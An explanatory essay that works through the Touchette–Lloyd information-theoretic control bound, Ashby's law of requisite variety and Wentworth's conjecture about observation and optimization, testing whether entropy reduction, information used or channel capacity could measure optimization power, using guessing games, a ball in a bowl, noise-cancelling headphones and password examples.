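# Can information-theoretic limits on control measure optimization power?

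## What does the control bound say?

Control theory studies how one system can steer another, as a thermostat does when it holds a room at 20 degrees. A chess program that beats every human player is a stronger optimizer than a beginner, but there is no agreed unit for how much stronger. Information had no agreed unit either until 1948, when Claude Shannon showed how to compute an amount of it from probabilities alone. Physicists and engineers have since used Shannon's quantities to prove limits on control. The most relevant one here ties how much a controller can narrow down the state of a system to how much information it uses about that system. Both amounts are measured in bits and can be calculated from the probabilities, so one of them might provide a unit for optimization power.

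### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

The entropy of a variable X, written H(X), is the average uncertainty about its value. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), then

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.81 bits, because its outcome is easier to predict. A string of five binary digits has log₂ 32 = 5 bits if all 32 strings are equally likely. Physicists often use natural logarithms and count in nats; one bit is about 0.69 nats.

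Mutual information, I(X;A), is the number of bits that knowledge of A removes from the uncertainty about X:

I(X;A) = H(X) − H(X|A),

where H(X|A) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows A. Suppose that X is the random 5-bit string and A is a copy of its first two digits. Three digits remain unknown, so I(X;A) = 5 − 3 = 2 bits. Partial knowledge counts in fractions. If X is one fair bit and A is a sensor reading that is wrong one time in ten, then 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the reading carries 0.53. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

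The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)].

If P is the fair coin and Q is the coin that favours heads three to one, then D(P‖Q) is 0.21 bits and D(Q‖P) is 0.19, so the order matters. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Mutual information is the divergence of the actual joint distribution of X and A from the one they would have if independent. For 5-bit strings, the entropy H(X) equals 5 minus the divergence of X's distribution from the uniform one, so lowering the entropy of a string means pushing its distribution away from uniform.

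### One step of control

The standard model has a single time step. A system starts in a state X, drawn from some starting distribution. A controller takes an action A, and the system ends in a state Y. The dynamics, P(Y|X,A), give the probability of each final state for every pair of starting state and action. The controller cannot change the dynamics and affects the outcome only through its policy, P(A|X), the rule by which it picks actions.

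A blind policy ignores the state X when choosing the action A, so the mutual information I(X;A) is 0. Control theorists call this open-loop control, and Touchette and Lloyd (2004) give the throttle and the hand brake as examples in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. A sighted policy, such as a thermostat's, lets the action depend on the state, and I(X;A) measures how much. This is called closed-loop or feedback control.

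An action's effect on entropy depends on how it maps initial states to final states. If it sends each state to a different final state, entropy stays the same. If it sends several states to the same final state, entropy falls. Noise can send one state to several final states, which tends to raise entropy. The net entropy reduction over the step is ΔH = H(X) − H(Y).

H(Y) here is the uncertainty of someone who does not know which action the controller took. In an earlier letter, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Touchette and Lloyd stress that measuring a system lowers uncertainty only for whoever reads the measurement. To lower it for people who have not seen the reading, the controller has to act on the system. They also grant that low entropy is necessary but not sufficient for control.

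Theorists studied limits of this sort well before 2000. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, W. Ross Ashby (1956) described a game played on a table of outcomes. One player, the disturbance, picks a row. The other, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column, trying to keep the number of different outcomes as small as possible. If no column contains the same outcome twice, a regulator with three columns facing nine rows cannot reduce the number of outcomes below 9/3 = 3. In logarithms, the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the regulator's moves. Ashby named this the law of requisite variety and summed it up as "only variety can destroy variety". His example is a press photographer with twenty subjects at different distances and in different light, who needs a camera with at least twenty settings.

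### The theorem and its proof

Touchette and Lloyd's result has the same shape. For any starting distribution and any policy,

ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X;A).

ΔH_blind, the blind baseline, is the largest entropy reduction that any blind policy can achieve under the same dynamics, over all starting distributions. Each bit of information about the state therefore lets the controller reduce entropy by at most one bit beyond this baseline. The proof in the 2004 paper takes four steps.

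1. By the definition of the baseline, no blind policy can lower the entropy of any starting distribution by more than ΔH_blind.
2. Take a sighted policy and consider only the occasions on which it chooses one particular action, a. On those occasions the starting state follows a narrower distribution, P(X|a), which Bayes' rule supplies. A blind policy that always took action a, on a system whose starting states followed P(X|a), would produce exactly the same final states. So the baseline applies, and H(Y|a) ≥ H(X|a) − ΔH_blind.
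3. The same holds for every action. Averaging over the actions, in proportion to how often the policy takes them, gives H(Y|A) ≥ H(X|A) − ΔH_blind.
4. Someone who does not know the action is at least as uncertain about the result as someone who does, so H(Y) ≥ H(Y|A). Subtracting from H(X) gives ΔH ≤ H(X) − H(X|A) + ΔH_blind, and H(X) − H(X|A) is the mutual information.

The second step matters most. The controller uses information to sort the starting states into narrower groups before acting, and its actions can then move different groups to overlapping sets of final states. The information does not make any single action more powerful.

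The proof also shows where a controller can fall short of the limit. With no inequality at all, the definitions give

ΔH = [H(X|A) − H(Y|A)] + I(X;A) − I(Y;A).

The bracketed term is the entropy reduction the actions achieve on their own narrowed groups of states, and it can be smaller than the baseline. The last term, I(Y;A), is the information about the chosen action that can be recovered from the final state. When it is positive, the controller has not made the groups' final states overlap fully, and it loses that many bits of entropy reduction.

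For example, a controller might act on a single bit, which it can either leave alone or flip. Both actions are shuffles, so the baseline is zero. If the controller reads the bit perfectly and flips it whenever it is 1, the bit always ends at 0. A fair bit then loses 1 bit of entropy for 1 bit of information, which meets the bound exactly. With the sensor that is wrong one time in ten, the controller uses 0.53 bits of information on a fair bit and removes 0.53 bits of entropy, which still meets the bound. But if the bit starts at 0 nine times in ten, Touchette and Lloyd's formulas give 0.21 bits of information used and no entropy removed, because the bit still has a 10 per cent chance of ending at 1. I(Y;A) is also 0.21 bits, which accounts for the whole difference between the information used and the entropy removed.

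Touchette and Lloyd's 2000 letter derives the same inequality by a different argument. It encloses the system, the controller and the surroundings in one closed system whose total entropy stays constant. Any decrease in the controlled system's entropy must then either be matched by an increase elsewhere or come from a correlation that the controller already had with the system. For this reason they call feedback control "essentially a zero sum game". The argument builds on Maxwell's demon, James Clerk Maxwell's imaginary being that sorts gas molecules by speed and so seems to violate the second law of thermodynamics. In physical units, each bit of the demon's information lets it turn at most an extra k_B T ln 2 of heat into work, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. The theorem itself doesn't depend on physics and holds for any set of states with probabilities on them.

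### A guessing game with five bits

A computer draws a 5-bit string X at random, with all 32 equally likely. A player, who may have seen some of the digits, enters a string A. If A matches X, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise, it outputs X. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible.

A player who sees nothing should enter any fixed string except 00000, such as 11111. The guess is right one time in 32, which gives the output 00000 a second way to occur. The output 00000 then has probability 2/32, thirty other strings have probability 1/32 each, and 11111 never appears. The output entropy is (2/32) × 4 + (30/32) × 5 = 4.94 bits. A player who sees the first digit can copy it and fill in the rest with ones. That guess is right for two of the 32 strings, which raises the probability of 00000 to 3/32 and lowers the entropy to 4.85 bits. Each further digit the player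 sees doubles the number of strings they can guess correctly.

| Digits seen = information used (bits) | Probability of output 00000 | Output entropy (bits) | Entropy reduction (bits) | Excess over the baseline (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/32 | 4.94 | 0.06 | −0.94 |
| 1 | 3/32 | 4.85 | 0.15 | −0.85 |
| 2 | 5/32 | 4.64 | 0.36 | −0.64 |
| 3 | 9/32 | 4.11 | 0.89 | −0.11 |
| 4 | 17/32 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
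| 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

The last column subtracts the blind baseline, which is 1 bit in this game. With the guess fixed at 11111, the only strings that the dynamics merge are 11111 and 00000. The output therefore determines the input except for which of those two it was, and that uncertainty is at most 1 bit. A starting distribution with half its weight on each of the two strings reaches the full bit. A blind player can't gain by choosing guesses at random, because a mixture of blind actions never beats the best single one, as Touchette and Lloyd stated in 2000 and proved in the 2004 paper.

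The first digit adds about 0.09 bits of entropy reduction, while the fifth adds 2.83. The theorem limits the total reduction the information can produce, but it doesn't determine how much each digit adds. With four digits seen, the player uses 4 bits. Of these, 1.89 can still be read from the output, because whenever the guess fails the output begins with the digits the player copied. The bracket in the identity above contributes only 0.06, and 0.06 + 4 − 1.89 gives the 2.17 in the table. The bound is 1 + 4 = 5 bits, more than twice the reduction the player achieves.

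The theorem can also be used in reverse, to infer the least information the player could have used. Someone who sees only the input and output strings, and finds that entropy fell by 2.17 bits, can conclude that the player used at least 1.17 bits of information. The player actually used 4. With strings of three digits or fewer, the observer can conclude nothing, although the player is plainly using what he sees.

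### Why the baseline covers every starting distribution

The baseline of 1 bit looks unfair to the player, because a blind player removes only 0.06 bits from the uniform start that he actually faces. But the theorem is false if blind and sighted players are compared on the same start, although that comparison would be tidier. The 2000 letter leaves room for this reading, since it defines the baseline only as the largest decrease that open-loop control can obtain. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) restates the theorem in the same words.

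A harsher version of the game shows this. A correct guess still gives 00000, but a wrong guess now makes the computer output one of the 31 other strings at random. Let X be one of four non-zero strings, equally likely, so that H(X) = 2. A player who sees the whole string always guesses right and removes all 2 bits, using 2 bits of information. A blind player guesses right one time in four, so his output has 4.53 bits of entropy overall and ΔH = 2 − 4.53 = −2.53. If this were the baseline, the bound would limit the sighted player to removing −2.53 + 2 = −0.53 bits, but he removes 2.

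The second step of the proof fails. Once the action is given, the sighted player is a blind player on a narrower distribution, here a single known string, and blind action does far better on one known string than on four. The baseline has to cover those narrowed distributions, and since a policy could produce any of them, Touchette and Lloyd take the maximum over all of them. In the harsher game that maximum is 0 bits, and the player who sees everything meets the bound exactly, with 2 ≤ 0 + 2.

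If the dynamics are deterministic, this maximum is log₂ k, where k is the largest number of starting states that a single action sends to the same final state. Ashby found the same constant in 1956. He considered tables in which an outcome appears k times within a column, so that a regulator who never changes his move still blocks some of the variety, and he found that the law loosens by log k. Before he simplifies it, his entropy version of the law limits the drop in entropy to the allowance for this passive blocking plus the mutual information between disturbance and response, which is the form of the control bound. Ashby assumes the allowance, while Touchette and Lloyd derive it from the dynamics. People who quote his law often forget the allowance. Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* (2001), counter with the example of a bacterium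 that copes with a complicated environment using only two actions, speeding up or slowing down its random movements.

The drawback of using a maximum is that the baseline can never be negative on a finite set of states, since a uniform start already has the highest possible entropy and cannot gain any. A controller that only holds a noisy system steady, so that H(Y) equals H(X), therefore never shows any reduction beyond the baseline, however strong the noise is.

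Work on systems that gain entropy by themselves avoids this by narrowing the comparison. Touchette and Lloyd tested their bound on the logistic map, a formula that turns a number x between 0 and 1 into r·x·(1 − x). For many values of r it produces chaos, meaning that nearby starting points drift apart exponentially. Touchette and Lloyd exclude starting distributions that already fill the whole interval. For the rest, blind control can do no better than choose the r with the slowest drift, and the baseline becomes negative. At r = 3.7825 the drift adds 0.41 nats (0.59 bits) of entropy per step, and a controller must get that much information from its sensor at every step to hold the system near a target. The system therefore cannot stay within an interval narrower than about 1.5 times the sensor's resolution. They simulated about 10,000 trajectories at each of four targets. No result broke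 the limit, and results came close to it when the sensor rounded its readings but fell well short of it when the sensor added Gaussian noise. They attribute the larger gap to overlap between groups of states that noisy readings fail to separate.

Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, treated the steady case directly, in continuous time. Their controller adds its own changes to those the system would undergo anyway. They prove that information must flow from the system to the control actions at least as fast as the system's entropy would begin to rise if the control stopped. They calculate that rise from the distribution the controller maintains, so the bound does not involve a maximum over other starting distributions. In one example, a bit flips spontaneously once per unit of time on average, and a controller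 keeps it at 0 for 70 per cent of the time. Although the bit's entropy stays constant, the controller needs at least 0.34 nats, about half a bit, of information per unit of time. The controller that uses only this minimum sometimes flips a correct bit to the wrong value, at a rate of 0.43, and one that never makes this mistake needs more information.

### Three candidates

Three quantities in the control bound might measure how strongly a system optimizes. The information used, I(X;A), measures how closely the controller's actions follow the state. The entropy reduction, ΔH, measures how much the range of outcomes has shrunk, whatever the cause. The excess reduction, ΔH − ΔH_blind, is the part of that shrinkage that the theorem limits by the information used. None of the three depends on a goal, so a player who always turned the string into 10110 would score the same as one who always produced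 00000. Whether a goal can be added to the bound is a separate question.

A measure of optimization power should be zero where nothing optimizes. Entropy reduction has trouble meeting this requirement, because a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl loses entropy without a controller. The measure should also be higher for better steering, so if two controllers face the same system, the one that brings about its outcome more reliably should score higher. And it should be the same for every observer, even if they describe the system's states in different detail or start with different probabilities for X. Shannon's quantities depend on a probability distribution over a chosen list of states, and the marble itself determines neither the list nor the probabilities.

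## Does falling entropy show that something is optimizing?

Suppose the computer in the guessing game ignores the player and outputs 00000 every time. If all 32 strings are equally likely at the start, the entropy falls from 5 bits to 0. The player's entry makes no difference, so he uses 0 bits of information. In the original game, a player had to see all five digits to get the same reduction. If entropy reduction measured optimization power, this computer would score the same as a player who always guesses correctly.

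Touchette and Lloyd call such dynamics dissipative. They point out that an action sending both 0 and 1 to 0 needs no information to make the result 0.

### A ball in a bowl

Entropy can also fall gradually. Take a ball in a bowl of thick oil, and let x be its position relative to the bottom, positive on one side and negative on the other. The oil makes the ball move at a speed proportional to its distance from the bottom:

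dx/dt = −kx.

The solution is x(t) = x(0)·e^(−kt), so every starting position moves closer to the bottom by the same factor. An observer who does not know exactly where the ball starts can describe its position by a probability density p₀(x). For a continuous variable, the sum in the entropy formula becomes an integral, and the result is the differential entropy:

h(X) = −∫ p(x) log₂ p(x) dx.

Its value depends on the coordinate used for x, but with x fixed as the position in centimetres, the calculation takes three steps.

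1. The ball is at x at time t exactly when it started at x·e^(kt).
2. The motion squeezes all starting positions together by the factor e^(kt). The total probability stays at 1, so the density rises by the same factor: p_t(x) = e^(kt)·p₀(x·e^(kt)).
3. The logarithm of the density therefore rises by kt/ln 2 everywhere. Entropy is minus the average of that logarithm, so h(X_t) = h(X_0) − kt/ln 2.

The entropy falls by k/ln 2 (about 1.44k) bits per unit of time, whatever the starting distribution. If k is 1 per second and the ball is equally likely to start anywhere in a 32-centimetre interval, the entropy starts at 5 bits. The interval halves every 0.69 seconds, removing one bit each time. After 3.5 seconds the interval is 1 centimetre wide and the entropy is 0. The entropy then keeps falling below 0, because a density can always get narrower. An observer who records positions only to the nearest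 centimetre would see the entropy stop at 0.

The fall in entropy does not violate the second law of thermodynamics, because the ball warms the oil and so raises the entropy of the surroundings. Refrigerators also export entropy, so exporting entropy does not help to distinguish optimizers from systems like the ball.

The bowl may not even cause the fall in entropy. The equation above leaves out the ball's velocity, which is reasonable in thick oil. If we include velocity, and friction makes it decay at a rate γ, the joint entropy of position and velocity falls by γ/ln 2 bits per unit of time for a bowl of any shape. The slope pushes equally on all balls at the same position, so it distorts the cloud of possible states without changing its area, and only friction shrinks it. A ball sliding on a flat table with the same friction loses entropy at the same rate as one in a steep bowl, although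 it may stop anywhere.

Similarly, friction lowers the joint entropy of billiard balls as they come to rest, but *The ground of optimization* gives them as an example of a system that does not optimize. The essay defines an optimizing system by its tendency to reach a small set of target states from many starting points despite disturbances. If someone moves one of the balls before they stop, they come to rest somewhere else.

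### Subtracting the blind baseline

One reply is to subtract the blind baseline, which is the entropy reduction that the dynamics can produce without any information. For the computer that always prints 00000, every action sends all 32 strings to the same output, so the baseline is log₂ 32 = 5 bits and the excess reduction is 5 − 5 = 0. For the ball, the only policy, blind or not, is to let it roll. That lowers the entropy by k/ln 2 bits per unit of time from every starting distribution, so the baseline equals the reduction and the excess is again 0.

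The control bound guarantees more than these two results: no system without a controller can ever have a positive excess.

A zero or negative excess is harder to interpret. Suppose the computer that always prints 00000 starts with only eight equally likely strings. It then removes 3 bits while the baseline is still 5, so the excess is −2. This negative value doesn't indicate bad steering, because the computer isn't steering at all.

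The ball's score of zero also depends on treating the slope as part of the dynamics. Many engineering controllers are proportional, meaning they push a system towards its target in proportion to its distance from it. Touchette and Lloyd analyse a simple one, which subtracts its estimate of the error from the position. The bowl can also be described as a proportional controller. In the time ln 2/k, the ball goes from x to x/2, which can be written as Y = X + A with A = −X/2. Under this description, a blind action adds the same amount to every position and leaves the entropy unchanged, so the baseline is 0 and the ball's excess is 1 bit, even though the ball moves exactly as before.

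To calculate the excess, someone must first divide the world into a controller and a controlled system, and the result depends on how they divide it. Engineers have a practical reason to call a thermostat a controller, since they can unplug it and watch what the room does, but they could call the bowl a controller for the same reason, since they can replace it with a flat plate and watch what the ball does. *The ground of optimization* describes a case in which no division looks right. A tree grows towards its full size and recovers when someone cuts off a branch, or even the trunk, but it doesn't separate into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. An observer who treats the tree as one system without a controller can never find a positive excess, however well it grows.

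### A reset button

The subtraction is also a problem when there clearly is a player. Suppose the computer accepts any of the 32 strings as an entry. Entering 11111 resets the computer's string to 00000, and the other 31 entries leave it unchanged. A player who always enters 11111 removes all 5 bits of entropy from a uniform start. A player who picks entries at random removes only 0.02 bits, because 11111 comes up one time in 32.

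The baseline is 5 bits, because the reset is a blind action that merges all 32 strings. The player who always uses the reset therefore has an excess of 0, the same as the computer that ignores its player. He chose the one useful entry out of 32, but no policy in this game can have an excess above 0, even if it reads the string first.

| Game, with a uniform start | Information used (bits) | Entropy reduction (bits) | Blind baseline (bits) | Excess (bits) |
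|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer always prints 00000 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Reset available, player always uses it | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Reset available, player enters strings at random | 0 | 0.02 | 5 | −4.98 |
| Original guessing game, player sees all five digits | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| The same, with a reset that the player never uses | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

A further problem, shown in the last two rows, is that an option the player doesn't know about can lower his excess. Suppose someone adds a reset to the original guessing game as a thirty-third entry and doesn't tell the player. He still sees all five digits, enters them and turns every string into 00000, but the baseline has risen from 1 bit to 5, so his excess drops from 4 to 0.

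The player who uses the reset knows which entry it is. That knowledge is valuable, but it is about the dynamics, and I(X;A) measures only knowledge about the string. Touchette and Lloyd note in their 2000 letter that a blind controller often has no reasonable way to tell which action is best.

The excess stays at 0 even if we make the missing knowledge part of the state. If the computer draws the reset code at random, the state consists of a 5-bit string and a 5-bit code. A player who has learned the code uses 5 bits of information about the state and removes the 5 bits of the string. The baseline is also 5 bits, because it is a maximum over all starting distributions. These include distributions in which the code is certain to be 11111, and from such a start a blind player can reset every string. Against a random code, a blind player removes only 5/32, or 0.16, bits. Knowing the code therefore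 lets the player remove 4.84 more bits, but none of this gain appears in the excess, because the theorem needs a baseline that covers every start.

### Ear plugs and headphones

Foam ear plugs muffle whatever sound arrives, so they act as a blind policy. Active noise-cancelling headphones act as a sighted policy, because they pick up the incoming sound with a microphone and play an inverted copy of it. If each cuts the sound pressure at the ear to a tenth, each lowers the differential entropy of the pressure at any given moment by log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits.

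The excess depends on what else the wearer could have done. If the wearer can only play sounds, a blind action shifts the pressure by a fixed amount, so the baseline is 0 and the headphones score 3.3 bits. If the wearer can choose between headphones and plugs, the plugs set the baseline at 3.3 bits and the headphones score 0. The headphones' only remaining advantage is that they can let voices through, which raises the entropy at the ear.

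One can count only the information that actions carry about the current state, in which case someone who picks or designs good ear plugs is not optimizing. This restriction keeps the link to the theorem, so a positive excess has a proven meaning. But it also means that a burglar who has memorised a safe's combination and opens it at the first attempt is not optimizing as he turns the dial, and neither is a traveller who swaps her headphones for plugs that work better.

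A defender of this answer could say the optimization happened earlier, when engineers tried out materials and kept the ones that muffled sound best. Their choices then depended on what they observed. That history is plausible, but the formula doesn't reliably detect the earlier optimization. In the game with the random code, the player had learned which entry to use, and the calculation counted this as 5 bits of information, but his excess was still zero.

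The other answer is that a good blind choice counts as optimization. This answer needs a weaker baseline than the best blind policy, and random choice is a natural candidate. Compared with random entries, using the reset scores 4.98 bits when there are 32 possible entries, but it would score 3.40 bits if there were only two, the reset and one that does nothing. The score therefore depends on how many useless entries the computer accepts. For ear plugs, nobody can write down the full list of alternatives, which might include wax, cotton wool, cardboard and leaving the room.

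A potter can design a bowl that brings balls to a particular place, but a natural valley of the same shape does this just as reliably. A measure that gives credit for good design must therefore either give the valley the same credit or take into account how each came about, and the ball's motion does not show this. *The ground of optimization* takes the view that people discover optimizing systems more than they design them. They put the world into a state from which it will move to the target by itself.

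For anyone relying on the control bound, excluding blind choices from optimization is more consistent. But excess reduction then measures whether a controller used information to do more than blind action could, which is narrower than what most people mean by optimization.

### Are plain attractors optimizers?

The argument so far has assumed that the ball should score zero, but *The ground of optimization* counts a ball in a valley as a weak optimizing system. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system a stronger one, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would otherwise stop it. The essay describes a continuous gradient between the two cases.

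*Defining optimization*, an undated overview, also counts attractors as optimizers, though boring ones, and says the more interesting cases are found among agents. It acknowledges that people care about optimization because it is unusual or impressive, which a ball rolling downhill isn't. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair describes optimization as steering a system's state into a smaller region of the possible states. He does not settle whether the ball is optimizing, but includes it among the examples that a formal definition should clarify.

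On this permissive view, the ball should score above zero, as it does under raw entropy reduction. But raw reduction still gives the wrong ranking. If the ball reaches the bottom on its own, adding the robot doesn't reduce entropy any further, yet the essay ranks the system with the robot higher because it can cope with more disturbances. The computer that always prints 00000 also still gets the highest possible score.

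Philosophers have debated the same cases in terms of goal-directedness. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, discusses theories on which a system has a goal if it can reach some state from many starting points and returns to it when something pushes it away. The kidneys and muscles of a mammal, which keep the water content of its blood near 90 per cent, pass this test. So does a marble in a bowl, which Bedau holds has no goal. He rejects the option of counting all such systems as goal-directed. Ernest Nagel, who defended a theory of this type, had admitted that the concept would then apply to nearly every process and distinguish nothing. Bedau adds that a broken system would count as pursuing whatever state its fault leads to, so a thermostat stuck on "heat" would have the goal of an overheated room.

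Defenders of these theories tried to exclude the marble by adding conditions, and Bedau finds a problem with each. Requiring two independent variables lets in a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. Requiring two independent restoring forces lets in a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated as well excludes the kidneys and muscles, since each responds only to the water in the blood.

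Nagel's last proposal comes closest to subtracting a baseline. He required that the system's own structure, and not just the laws of nature, produce the balance between disturbance and correction. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. If the governor is disconnected from the engine, its arms can have any spread at any engine speed. Bedau replies that a marble in a bowl also stops returning to its place if the bowl shatters. The same reply applies to the excess reduction, since the bowl can be described as either part of the dynamics or a proportional controller.

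Tugby (2024) likewise finds it hard to state such a theory in a way that avoids counterexamples without becoming circular or trivial. Bedau thinks the search for a purely quantitative description, with no reference to value, is misguided. If he is right, we can't distinguish the marble from the kidneys by counting bits unless we also consider what is good or bad for something.

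## Does the information a controller uses measure how well it steers?

The information used, I(X;A), is zero for every blind policy, including that of the player who always enters the reset code without looking at the string. But a measure of optimization power should also rank the players who do look, and I(X;A) ranks them badly, because a player can use a lot of information and change nothing, or use a little and change almost everything.

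### Information that does no work

Suppose a player in the guessing game sees all five digits and enters the opposite of each, so that 01100 becomes 10011. His entry never matches the computer's string, so the computer always outputs the string itself and the entropy stays at 5 bits. A player who copies the string uses the same 5 bits of information and removes all 5 bits of entropy. A blind player removes 0.06 bits, which is still more than the player who enters opposites.

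Mutual information depends only on how well someone could work out the string from the entry. Any rule that gives each of the 32 strings its own entry uses 5 bits, and there are about 2.6 × 10³⁵ such rules. A player who picked one of them at random would match the computer's string one time in 32 on average, no better than a blind guess. About three in four of these rules match at most one string.

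Actions can also carry information that cannot affect the outcome. A dashboard camera records millions of bits about the road. If its recordings count as actions, I(X;A) is very large, but the car goes where it would have gone without the camera.

A controller can also use good information badly by reacting too strongly. Touchette and Lloyd analyse this for their proportional controller, which moves a position X back towards 0. The position has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with variance P, and the sensor adds Gaussian noise with variance N. The reading then carries ½ log₂(1 + P/N) bits about the position. If the controller subtracts the whole reading, it cancels the position and leaves the noise, so the entropy falls by ½ log₂(P/N). If it subtracts only the fraction P/(P+N) of the reading, the entropy falls by ½ log₂(1 + P/N), the most the theorem allows.

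When the noise has four times the variance of the position, the reading carries 0.16 bits of information about the position. The cautious controller removes 0.16 bits of entropy, while the one that subtracts the whole reading adds one bit. Both use the same information, because multiplying a reading by a nonzero constant doesn't change how much information it carries.

Touchette and Lloyd define a controller's efficiency as its gain over blind control divided by the information it uses. In the guessing game with a uniform start, the efficiency is 0.09 for a player who sees one digit, 0.53 for one who sees four, 0.99 for one who sees all five, and slightly negative for the player who enters opposites. These players differ mostly in efficiency, which a ranking by information alone would leave out.

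### How much information can an observer detect?

The information a controller uses could still be useful as something an observer infers from the outcomes. The control bound gives a minimum for it, but that minimum can be well below the true amount. The player who sees four digits and fills in the last with a 1 uses 4 bits, but the bound shows only that he uses at least 1.17.

The observer can get a better estimate by choosing a different start or by switching to the harsher game, in which a wrong guess produces a random non-zero string. The player follows the same rule in each case.

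| Game | Starting strings | Entropy removed (bits) | Blind baseline (bits) | Least information inferred (bits) | Information used (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | All 32 | 2.17 | 1 | 1.17 | 4 |
| Original | The 16 ending in 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Original | The 16 ending in 0 | 0 | 1 | None | 4 |
| Harsher | All 32 | 1.52 | 0 | 1.52 | 4 |
| Harsher | The 16 ending in 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

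If every string ends in 1, the player always guesses right, and in the harsher game the bound then reveals all 4 bits. If every string ends in 0, he always guesses wrong and the bound reveals nothing, although he still copies four digits. An observer who doesn't know the player's rule would have to try many starts to find the one that reveals the bits.

An observer who can also see the entries can skip the last step of the proof, which replaces H(Y|A) with the larger H(Y). With all 32 strings in the original game, skipping it raises the inferred information from 1.17 to 3.06 bits. But someone who sees both the strings and the entries can calculate I(X;A) directly, without the theorem.

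### Wentworth's question

John Wentworth, who writes about the theory of agents, conjectured that a system can gain at most N bits of optimization by observing N bits of information. This resembles the control bound, but he defines optimization differently.

His set-up has four variables. The goal G is a long string of random bits. The observable O is a fact about the environment that has nothing to do with the goal. The system chooses its action A using G and O, and the environment then produces an outcome Y from A and O. If the system steers well, someone who sees only the outcome should be able to tell what the goal was. Wentworth therefore counts the bits of optimization as

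C = max I(G;Y),

where the maximum covers every rule for choosing A from G and O. For a system that cannot observe O, it covers only the rules that use G alone.

In communication theory, this maximum is called the capacity of a channel. The goal is the message, O is the noise, and the outcome is what the receiver gets. Unusually, the sender here may know the noise while the receiver does not.

Capacity measures how many different outcomes a system can bring about on demand, so it can differ greatly from entropy reduction. If a button opens a thousand doors at once, its user can choose between only two outcomes and so has 1 bit of capacity. One commenter argued that whoever wired the doors to the button did the rest of the optimization.

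In Wentworth's first example, A, O and Y are single bits. The outcome Y is the XOR of A and O, which is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. O is a fair coin flip. A system that cannot see O gets 0 or 1 with equal chance whatever it does, so its capacity is 0. A system that sees O can set A equal to O to get 0 or to the opposite of O to get 1, so its capacity is 1 bit, and observing one bit has added exactly one bit of optimization.

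Observing O also adds one bit of capacity per bit observed whenever O only shifts the result. Suppose a dial with 32 positions slips forward by 0, 1, 2 or 3 places at random after someone sets it. A user who doesn't know the slip has a capacity of 5 − 2 = 3 bits. A user who knows it in advance can correct for it and has a capacity of 5 bits, so observing the slip provides 2 bits of information and adds 2 bits of capacity.

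*On Error Exponents of Encoder-Assisted Communication Systems* (2020) studies a similar arrangement, in which a helper sees the noise on a communication channel and sends the transmitter a limited description of it. For Gaussian noise, this raises the capacity by exactly the rate at which the helper sends, according to *The Secrecy Capacity of The Gaussian Wiretap Channel with Rate-Limited Help* (2022). The increase is the same if the helper informs the receiver instead.

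### Locks and passwords

The conjecture fails when O decides whether an action works. Suppose A is a 10-digit binary number and O is again a fair coin flip. The environment outputs A if A's last digit equals O, and 0 otherwise. A system that knows O can set the last digit to match and use the other nine for its message, so its capacity is about 9 bits. A system that doesn't know O loses half its messages, so its capacity is about 5 bits. With 1,000 digits, the capacities are about 999 and 500 bits, so observing one bit adds about 499 bits of capacity.

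Wentworth's own counterexample replaces the coin flip with a random 50-bit password. The action consists of a million-bit message and a guess at the password. The outcome is the message if the guess is right and 0 otherwise. A system that doesn't know the password guesses it with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, so its capacity is 2⁻⁵⁰ × 1,000,000, or about a billionth of a bit. A system that knows the password has a capacity of about a million bits. Observing 50 bits therefore adds about a million bits of capacity, or about 20,000 for each bit observed.

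Wentworth then asked how much one observed bit can add at most, and expected roughly a doubling. A system that cannot see O can guess it. If O is a fair bit, the guess is right half the time, so the system should achieve about half of what it would if it could see O. In the password example, 50 bits give 50 doublings. Another commenter thought one bit could at most triple the capacity, provided the system could already send something without it. Others doubted that any limit existed.

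A limit that only multiplies the blind capacity can't be right, because capacity rises from 0 to 1 bit in the XOR example. Requiring the blind capacity to be above 0 doesn't help. If O is 1 in 51 per cent of cases, a system that always assumes O is 1 has a capacity of about 0.0003 bits, and seeing O raises this to 1 bit, more than 3,000 times as much.

A limit with a fixed allowance does hold. If O is a fair bit, then

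C_sighted ≤ 2 C_blind + 2.

The proof takes three steps.

1. Let the receiver see O too, which can only increase the capacity. The sighted system's capacity is then at most the average of I₀ and I₁, where I₀ is the information that the outcome carries about its action when O is 0, and I₁ is the same when O is 1.
2. Let a blind system choose its actions with the same frequencies as the sighted system does when O is 0. If the receiver knew O, the outcome would carry at least ½ I₀ bits, since O really is 0 half the time. Not knowing O costs the receiver at most 1 bit, so C_blind ≥ ½ I₀ − 1. The same argument applies to I₁.
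3. It follows that I₀ and I₁ are each at most 2 C_blind + 2, and so is their average.

For n fair bits, the same argument gives C_sighted ≤ 2ⁿ (C_blind + n). Information therefore limits capacity, but the limit grows exponentially with the number of bits. Depending on the environment, a 50-bit observation might add nothing to capacity, add 50 bits, or multiply it by about 10¹⁵.

### What does a lock cost?

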